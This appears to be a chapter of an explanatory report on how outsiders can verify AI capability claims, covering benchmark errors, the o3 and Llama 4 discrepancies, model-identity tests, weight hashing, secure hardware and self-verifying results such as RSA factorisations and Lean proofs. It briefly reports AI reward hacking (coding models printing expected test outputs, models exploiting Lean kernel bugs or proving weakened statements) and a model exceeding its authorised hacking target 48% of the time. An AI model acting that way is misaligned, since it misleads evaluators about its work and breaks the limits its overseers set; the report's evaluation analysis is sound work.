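### Faulty tasks and exploited scorers

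A test can contain wrong answers, and a rerun repeats them because it uses the same answer key. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch released a corrected version, having fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models' scores rose across the board but their rankings stayed similar.

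Comparisons between models held up fairly well after the correction, because the faulty problems had lowered all their scores, but claims that models could solve only a certain share of such problems did not, because some of the failures were Epoch's mistakes. A trend that combines scores from the old and new versions would also show progress that never happened.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help expose leaks. Where the key is wrong, a strong model's answer should differ from it. If the model often gives the key's wrong answers, it may have been exposed to the key, although it could also have made the same mistakes as the problems' authors.

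Models can also earn points without doing the task, as when a coding model writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible hacking tasks would go beyond their authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. A model that ignores the limits of a task may get answers from places the designer never considered. It could do this in every rerun, so outsiders could detect it only by reading the transcripts. ARC Prize publishes replays of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so outsiders can check for this without paying for a run.

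### Benchmarks at their ceiling

OpenAI's launch post says that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with 98% and ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test itself, on games it does not publish. Astra scored 99.9% with the provider adapter and 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness.

OpenAI doesn't say who ran FrontierMath. It says in a general note in the post that evaluations of GPT models took place in its research environment or through its API, which would fit a test by either OpenAI or Epoch. The exact score is 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. The scores the post first gave for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, 87.8% and 73.2%, also match whole numbers of problems out of 41 (36 and 30). OpenAI has access to only part of the benchmark, so a score on all 41 would have needed Epoch's cooperation. Epoch probably ran at least the problems it withholds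 from OpenAI, but neither organisation's page confirms this.

With only 41 problems, a score of 40 is imprecise. The simple standard error is 2.4 percentage points, which would put the top of the 95% interval above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works for scores near 100%, runs from 87% to just under 100%. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also uncertain. In the most favourable case for Astra, it solved every problem that Fable 5.1 solved, so their results differ on four problems, all in Astra's favour. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight.

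*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem later in September, so each problem has now been solved by at least one model. This is different from a model solving all of them in one run.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached the ceiling very quickly. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading model ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize announced the benchmark on 25 March 2026, little more than five months before Astra's release. The ability to play these games is no longer in doubt, but the score can't be used to measure how much better the next model is.

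A checker can sometimes find another measure on which models can still improve. ARC Prize counted moves and found that Astra used 51.7% fewer per level than the typical human player, on average. A checker can also use an index that combines many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. These differences are small and uncertain. In an earlier set of scores from Epoch AI, Sol's 90% interval ran from 158.7 to 164.4. The breakdown by subject is more informative, because it shows Astra three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering despite its overall lead.

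### What a full rerun costs, and who pays

Rerunning GPQA Diamond is cheap. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so if it uses 20,000 tokens per question, one run of the 198 questions costs about $200 and ten runs cost about $2,000. Running the 7,000 independent questions needed to separate 85.7% from 84.5% would cost $7,000 per model, but nobody has written that many.

Larger collections of tests cost somewhat more. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra, at maximum effort, generated 54.3 million output tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Those tokens would cost about $2,700 at list price, and input would be extra. Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. The average task took 19.2 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so a few hundred tasks would take days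 unless the checker ran many at once.

Tests in which models act over many steps are much more expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, and about $359,000 in total. ARC Prize depends on donations and lists AI research labs among its donors. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath. The organisations best able to check these claims therefore depend partly on money from the companies making them. These arrangements don't show that any score is wrong, and ARC Prize published a result for its standard harness that was much less flattering to OpenAI.

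New benchmarks will probably be harder for independent checkers to afford. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes its researcher Greg Burnham's view that classic reasoning tests are no longer useful. Burnham thinks new ones must give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. Longer tasks use more tokens, and answers that are hard to grade need paid experts to assess them.

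Outsiders with little money can still catch large exaggerations on a benchmark whose questions are public. If a developer claims 95% and the true rate is 80%, the model would typically score about 15 points below the claim on a random sample of 50 questions, with a standard error of 5.7 points. Running that sample would cost $50 at a dollar per question.

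## Checking that the tested model is the released model

A rerun can confirm a developer's score only if the checker tests the same model the developer tested. An accurate score can still mislead if the developer measured it on a version or at a setting that customers never get, as happened with OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2% when most rivals scored around 2%. Epoch AI then tested the released model and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The ARC Prize Foundation itself tested both the announced and released versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and the released version scored lower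 there too.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI's test) | about 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computation | 75.7% | 41% (low effort) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computation | 87.5% | 53% (medium effort) |

The drop could come from different questions, less computation or a different model. Different questions can't explain the ARC-AGI-1 results, because ARC Prize used its semi-private set both times. On FrontierMath the questions may well have changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's comparison of an older set of 180 problems with the 290 in its own test. If the larger set contained all 180 plus 110 new problems, and the preview solved 45 of the old problems and none of the new ones, it would still have scored 45/290, or 16%. Chance is not a good explanation either, because a gap of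 15 points is about four standard errors.

Computation affected the scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview used 172 times as much computation for its higher ARC-AGI-1 score as for its lower one. Every setting of the released model used less computation than the version ARC Prize had tested. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said the FrontierMath score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings".

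ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the model had also changed between preview and release. The released o3 could handle images and was tuned for chat, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but did not train the released model directly on that dataset.

Outsiders can't work out how much of the gap between 76% and 53% came from computation and how much from the model. The preview gained 12 points from 172 times the computation, while the released model gained 12 points between low and medium effort, where its cost per task (measured on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set) only doubled. These rates differ too much to extrapolate from one model to the other. Separating the two causes would require running both models with equal computation, and only OpenAI has the preview.

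At the high-effort setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which is close to the preview's score but could mislead a checker, because ARC Prize found that the tasks a model finished first tended to be the ones it got right. Counting the missing answers as wrong gives about 30%. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard.

Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, which might cause benchmark "disparities". Those changes were sensible for a product, but they made the December scores a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

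### Who owned FrontierMath

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath made o3's 25.2% score harder to trust. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the questions and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch may test any developer's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set when it published this explanation, after the o3 announcement, so nobody could check in December whether o3 did worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked.

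The agreement also barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before launching the benchmark in November 2024, but the public learned of the funding only on the day of the record score. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it. Epoch admitted it should have communicated more clearly and promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

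OpenAI ran the December test itself, on a benchmark it owned, and Epoch's independent score is for a different model. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI's access to them doesn't easily explain the later drop in score either, since it had the same access when it built the released version.

### Meta's Llama 4

When Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4*). The model people could download was different. The Verge reported, in an article archived in the AI Incident Database, that Meta's fine print described the leaderboard version as "optimized for conversationality".

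LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores, *R*_A and *R*_B. On the usual scale it is

1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

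A model that leads by 100 points should therefore win about 64% of the votes.

The downloadable Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the customised model's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena still said Meta should have been clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results for public review.

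Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Rerunning only GPQA Diamond would have missed the problem, because Epoch's score for Maverick was within three points of the reported one.

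### Picking the best of many variants

Meta had also tested many other versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about two million LMArena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To trace unannounced models, the researchers collected another 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They found 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, or 43 from Meta when the separate vision leaderboard is included. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the one it liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

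Even if all *N* variants are equally good, the highest of their scores will on average exceed the true score by the standard error of a single variant's score times a factor that grows slowly with *N*. For a model facing evenly matched opponents whose scores are already known, the standard error after *n* votes is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equal variants tested | Factor | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
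|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

If a developer tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1200 and publishes only the highest score, it can expect to publish about 1213 after 3,000 votes each. That score implies a 52% chance of beating a rival whose true score is also 1200, when the real chance is 50%. This small error can move a model up several places where scores are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point difference is ordinary noise, since each score has a margin of error of about 20 points.

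The researchers' simulation suggested much larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena (formerly LMArena) replied that the original chart drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the table above.

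Arena is right about noise. For a developer to gain 100 points by picking the best of ten variants, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the differences would have to be real. Arena argues in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that real differences are no problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is less convincing, because a variant can win more votes without being more capable in general, as Maverick's leaderboard version seems to have done. Willison also objected that withholding scores deprives the public of useful information about how well a developer is doing.

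Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the model's score stayed "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes cast after release. Those votes carry no selection bias, so the 13-point gain would disappear if Arena used only them, and would shrink to about 8 points if it pooled them with 3,000 earlier votes.

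Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) covers the Llama 4 problem more directly. A developer that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. The newer text of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules and still lets developers test several variants privately.

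### Models that outsiders can't test again

Even an honest developer may change or retire the snapshot it tested, and infrastructure faults can degrade a model's answers while its weights stay the same. In 2025, such faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). If every affected request had failed, a benchmark score of 85% would have dropped to 71% at the peak. Once a developer retires a snapshot, outsiders can't rerun the test, so checkers should save full transcripts while they can.

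Leaderboards also retire models. Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 models to voters but officially listed only 47 models as retired.

Outsiders can't rerun tests on a restricted release either. In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners, and partners who depend on continued access have a reason to soften their criticism. Scores for such a preview may not apply to a later public model with a similar name, as happened with o3.

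Outsiders cannot query a model that a developer keeps for internal use. If the developer later releases it, outsiders need a way to check that the released model produced the earlier results.

### Testing whether two interfaces serve the same model

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable test, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. Comparing many answers statistically works better. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same 25 prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to a commercial interface, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. They then counted how many positions in each pair of answers contained the same token or character.

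Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources match in 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources are identical, it should be close to zero. The checker shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the statistic each time to see how large it could get by chance. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

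In simulations, this test detected watermarked or quantized models (those whose weights are stored less precisely to save money) 77.4% of the time, the median across conditions. In 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial interfaces for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. False alarms can't explain that many, since a 1% error rate would produce about 0.3. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose interfaces all passed, but the researchers disclosed this in the paper and no provider saw the results before publication.

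A determined provider can defeat the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized model, the test flagged the substitution no more often than it would wrongly flag the genuine model. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Some interfaces return log probabilities, which contain much more information than text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x", averaged the log probabilities of the possible first tokens, and compared the averages from two dates. They tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so 0.5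 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, as Gao and colleagues did | 0.670 | $146 |
| Scoring 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Tracking log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cheap method could detect a single step of further training. In over four months of monitoring 189 real interfaces, it found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per interface per year at six of the providers. But only 23% of the interfaces accessible through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the log probabilities the method relies on.

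The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's text output. At temperature zero a model picks its most probable next token, so its first token is usually the same every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost tied, so the first token varies. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The checker sends many random prompts three times each, keeps those whose first token varies, and later tests whether they still vary in the same way. The researchers tried this on 131 interfaces and found suitable prompts for most of them, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

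A checker can run such a test before and after a benchmark to see whether the model changed in between. The test can't show whether a change made the model worse, or whether new weights or new hardware caused it. It also needs a reference. Anyone can run the released weights of an open-weight model such as Maverick and compare their answers with those on the leaderboard, but outsiders had no copy of the o3 preview to use as a reference. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many methods need internal data that hosted services don't provide, and tries to use the reasoning summaries that users can see instead.

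### Publishing a hash of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. Developers can use this to fix a model's identity in four steps:

1. The developer calculates the hash of the weights and publishes it before the test.
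2. The evaluator calculates the hash of the weights it actually tests, and reports it with the score.
3. The developer releases the model and states its hash.
4. Anyone who has the weights recalculates the hash and compares it.

Publishing a hash of the tested model's weights takes almost no effort for open-weight models, and it would have exposed the Maverick substitution immediately. It also works for a model that a developer keeps internal for a year and then releases. The developer should publish the hash before it sees the test questions. In the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes, the company sees the test data before it commits to a model, which gives it a chance to fit the model to the test.

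A matching hash shows only that the hashed files are identical. The system prompt, effort setting and tools can still differ between the tested and released models, so the developer should also hash a file that lists them. A mismatch can be harmless, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

Customers of a closed model can't calculate its hash, because they don't have the weights. The provider could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Cryptographers are working on proofs that a particular answer came from the weights the provider committed to, and some of these proofs keep the weights secret. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) deals with the simpler case of a public model. A trusted registrar records the commitment and publishes an identifier that users can check later computations against.

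These proofs used to be far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles models of 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the layers. If a provider altered one layer out of 80 and the verifier sampled eight at random, the verifier would catch the change 10% of the time. Swapping the whole model would alter every layer, so any sample would include altered layers. The prototype uses test parameters that aren't secure against whoever generated them, and it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is also meant to keep the weights secret, but it was demonstrated on a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

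### Signing a test run in secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running benchmarks in this area. The developer loads its weights, and the evaluator loads the questions and marking code. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that identifies the model and code it ran, along with the result. A public registry publishes the statement. Customers can request a signed statement from the live service and check that it identifies the same model.

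This could address both problems with o3. The signed statements would show that the preview and the product were different models, and an evaluator could test a secret model on secret questions without either side handing over its material.

The hardware slows a model down only a little. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%, and the wait for the first token grew by 16%. With a single request, output fell by 15%. Frontier models run across many chips, though, and the experiment didn't measure the slowdown from protecting the connections between them.

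Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the AI company, and they need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model. The biggest obstacle is that providers have to choose to offer signed statements. Even if they do, a developer could test 27 variants in secure hardware and publish only the best signed result. To prevent this, the registry would have to record every test before it starts and list those whose results were never published.

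## Checking results that carry their own proof

An outsider can check some claims from the model's output alone, without access to the model or a signed record of a test. This works when a problem is very hard to solve but its answer is easy to test. Finding a lock's combination may take days, but anyone can try a proposed one in seconds, and it opens the lock no matter who found it. The same is true of finding the secret factors of a large number, proving a theorem formally, and finding many kinds of software flaws.

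An output that carries its own proof settles a claim that such a result exists, but outsiders need other evidence to check claims about how often the model succeeds, how much the result cost and how little people helped.

### Factoring RSA-896

An RSA number is the product of two large primes. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering those primes, and the company behind it published a list of RSA numbers decades ago as a challenge. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored one of them, RSA-896, with Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). Weis posted the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896* (2026).

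Anyone can start the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391. The last three digits of a product depend only on the last three digits of its factors, so the full product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. One line of Python multiplies the complete numbers in well under a second. The checker should copy RSA-896 from an older list of the challenge numbers, because anyone can pick two primes and publish their product as RSA-896. If the multiplication works, the factorisation is correct whether or not Weis is honest.

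Finding the factors is much harder. RSA-260, the previous record, has a 130-digit factor, and there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. Hall guessed in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that whoever factored RSA-260 had tried randomly chosen primes one by one, but no computer could finish such a search. The practical method looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target. For example, 10² − 3² = 91, so 91 = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a number the size of RSA-260, a program has to collect billions of arithmetic relations before it can construct a suitable pair of squares.

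The two factors of RSA-896 don't show how Weis and Claude divided the work. In his post, Weis says only that he factored the number "with Claude". *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) adds that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Claude may have planned and run most of the project, or it may have written routine code to Weis's design, and only a record of the work could show which. Measuring how much Claude helped would also require estimating how long a similar engineer would have taken without it.

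Accounts of the earlier record changed within a week while the result stayed the same. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted one factor of RSA-260. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) printed both factors the same day, so readers could check them immediately. Hall reported a day later that Lu seemingly hadn't used AI, though there were conflicting reports about Devin, Cognition's AI agent. Lu had credited paper and pencil, perhaps as a joke, and a colleague suggested the work had taken seven months.

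Lu published a technical account on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's summary in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Devin agents helped write and tune the GPU code and organise the runs, and the main computation took about two weeks. It used about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000. At the same price per GPU-day, the 30 GPU-years for RSA-896 would be worth about $930,000. This is only a rough guide because the GPUs may have differed and Anthropic's would otherwise have been idle.

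Neither record means that AI can break the encryption people use today. Lu used a known algorithm, and Cook estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

### What the proof checker Lean certifies

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is also easier to check than to find, but only for a specialist with enough time. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a release far too large for specialists to check quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

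About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Lean's library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians have produced such proofs of the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

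A Lean file contains a precise statement and code that constructs its proof. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the code, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign on page 40, but the kernel would reject any proof that depended on it.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that AI-written code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. A careful checker can proceed in four steps:

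1. Compile the code from a clean copy, with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the developer used.
2. Ask Lean to list the assumptions behind the main theorem. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms. If the author left a gap or added a convenient assumption, the list includes it.
3. Check the compiled proof again with a separately written kernel.
4. Read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses that doesn't come from Mathlib.

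The third step protects against a soundness bug, a fault that could let the kernel accept a false theorem, because a false proof would have to pass two different programs. Xena notes that Lean has had one such bug and could have more. These bugs matter more when a model writes the proof, because a model that has learned to get its code accepted may exploit a fault that a human author would never notice. Software can do almost all of the first three steps, but the fourth needs someone who understands the problem.

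### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks that the code proves the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what the accompanying paper claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might mistakenly write it in Lean as "there are infinitely many pairs of different primes *p* and *q* with *p* − *q* ≤ 2", which is easy to prove because every pair with *p* less than *q* satisfies it.

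This statement has a flaw that is easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 101 = 0. The pair 3 and 101 therefore meets the condition, as does 3 with any larger prime. A model could prove the statement in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, though it would show nothing about twin primes. A model can make this mistake without being dishonest, but rewarding it for accepted proofs encourages the easy version.

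The code can also prove a theorem that is true and interesting but weaker than the paper's main claim. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's count that 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, or 13%, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

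Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and suspects that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. It would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of faking those proofs. But a reader who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result" will be wrong about one time in eight. Even for the other 252 or so theorems, someone has to confirm that the Lean statement and its definitions are faithful to the original theorem. Xena reports that, as of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's release.

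None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three were withdrawn because of one error, and about 55% of all the papers had no code, so an error in a random paper would more likely than not have started in one without code. A better reason to trust the formalised results is that Lean checks each step of their proofs.

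Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but people had been reading them for only a day, so 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share that are wrong. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's warning that some results without formal proofs may contain mistakes. Outsiders can now supply some of the missing formal proofs. Taylor describes how a mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can formalise a paper, so specialists could start with the results they most want to use.

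### The missing denominator

The same manuscripts could come from models with very different success rates, so readers need to know how many problems the model attempted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of approximately 4,000. The model produced a result on 372 of them, or about 9.3%. The last column assumes, for illustration, that every attempt used three hours of computing, whether or not it succeeded.

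| Problems attempted | Share with a result | Computing time per result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 93% | 3.2 hours |
| 4,000 (OpenAI's figure) | 9.3% | 32 hours |
| 40,000 | 0.93% | 323 hours |

A model with the first record would be a dependable tool for research mathematics, while one with the last would look more like a very expensive search that occasionally succeeds. The actual success rate is remarkable for open research problems, but a mathematician who brings the model one problem should expect it to fail. If ten problems were about as hard as OpenAI's, and success on each were independent, the model would have a 38% chance of solving none of them.

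The three-hour figure comes from Chen, who reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If that estimate covers only the successful runs, and the failed runs took just as long, the total is the 32 hours in the table. Neither figure includes checking the manuscripts, which may take a specialist far longer than three hours for results without Lean code.

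The 372 problems behind the 9.3% include some on which the model made progress without solving them, so the rate of complete solutions is lower. If OpenAI picked 4,000 problems that looked suitable for AI, the model would do worse on open problems in general.

OpenAI's figures also leave out how many proofs the model offered. Suppose it offered proofs for 1,000 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI's checks rejected 628 of those proofs. The success rate would still be 9.3%, but 63% of the model's proofs would be wrong. If it had offered only 400 proofs and admitted failure on the other problems, the success rate could be the same with only 7% of its proofs wrong. Mathematicians would find the second model much more useful, because they could usually trust its proofs.

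*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) also describes most of the 4,000 attempts as single-prompt. These reports are useful evidence about human help, but they don't establish how many times OpenAI ran the same prompt. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its runs has about a 9.6% chance of solving it at least once in five independent runs. Only OpenAI's logs could show the number of runs.

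Correct proofs can still raise questions about credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians criticised OpenAI's adherence to academic norms in some earlier results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Lean can help check correctness, but it can't detect a missing credit for someone else's idea. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study for the October release and set up procedures for revisions and citations. Its public record of changes let outsiders see the withdrawals and the reason for them within a day.

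### Two gold-medal claims from 2025

When a proof is written in ordinary prose, the claim may depend on who marks it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and earned 35 out of 42 points. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think system.

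OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to mark each proof independently and agree on the score. They were qualified, but OpenAI had chosen them, and they didn't have the official marking guidelines. The competition's own coordinators marked Google's proofs, using the same criteria as for students. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, argued that nobody could claim a medal without being marked under the official guidelines.

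The objection had some merit because the threshold for gold was exactly 35 points, so one deduction would have turned either medal into silver. If official markers had a 5% chance of taking a point off each of OpenAI's five proofs, its chance of keeping the gold would have been only 77%. But OpenAI published the proofs, so any competent mathematician could mark them. The proofs were good evidence for the broader claim that a model could write correct solutions to problems this hard, whether or not they would have earned every point.

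Official marking didn't show how either company got its answers. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation could not validate the methods, including the computation used or any human involvement. Google disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on IMO questions. This is legitimate elicitation, but readers should know about it when comparing the model with unaided students.

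Six problems are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, since the 95% Wilson interval for solving five out of six is 44% to 97%. The two medal claims were important in 2025 because no general-purpose language model had reached that level before, but neither showed how reliably a model would solve new Olympiad problems.

### An enzyme that two groups found

Biological discoveries take longer to check than factors or formal proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Other laboratories can look for the same genes in the databases and test what the enzymes do. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported in early October that the enzymes' function was still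 unknown.

The dispute is about how Anthropic arrived at the finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

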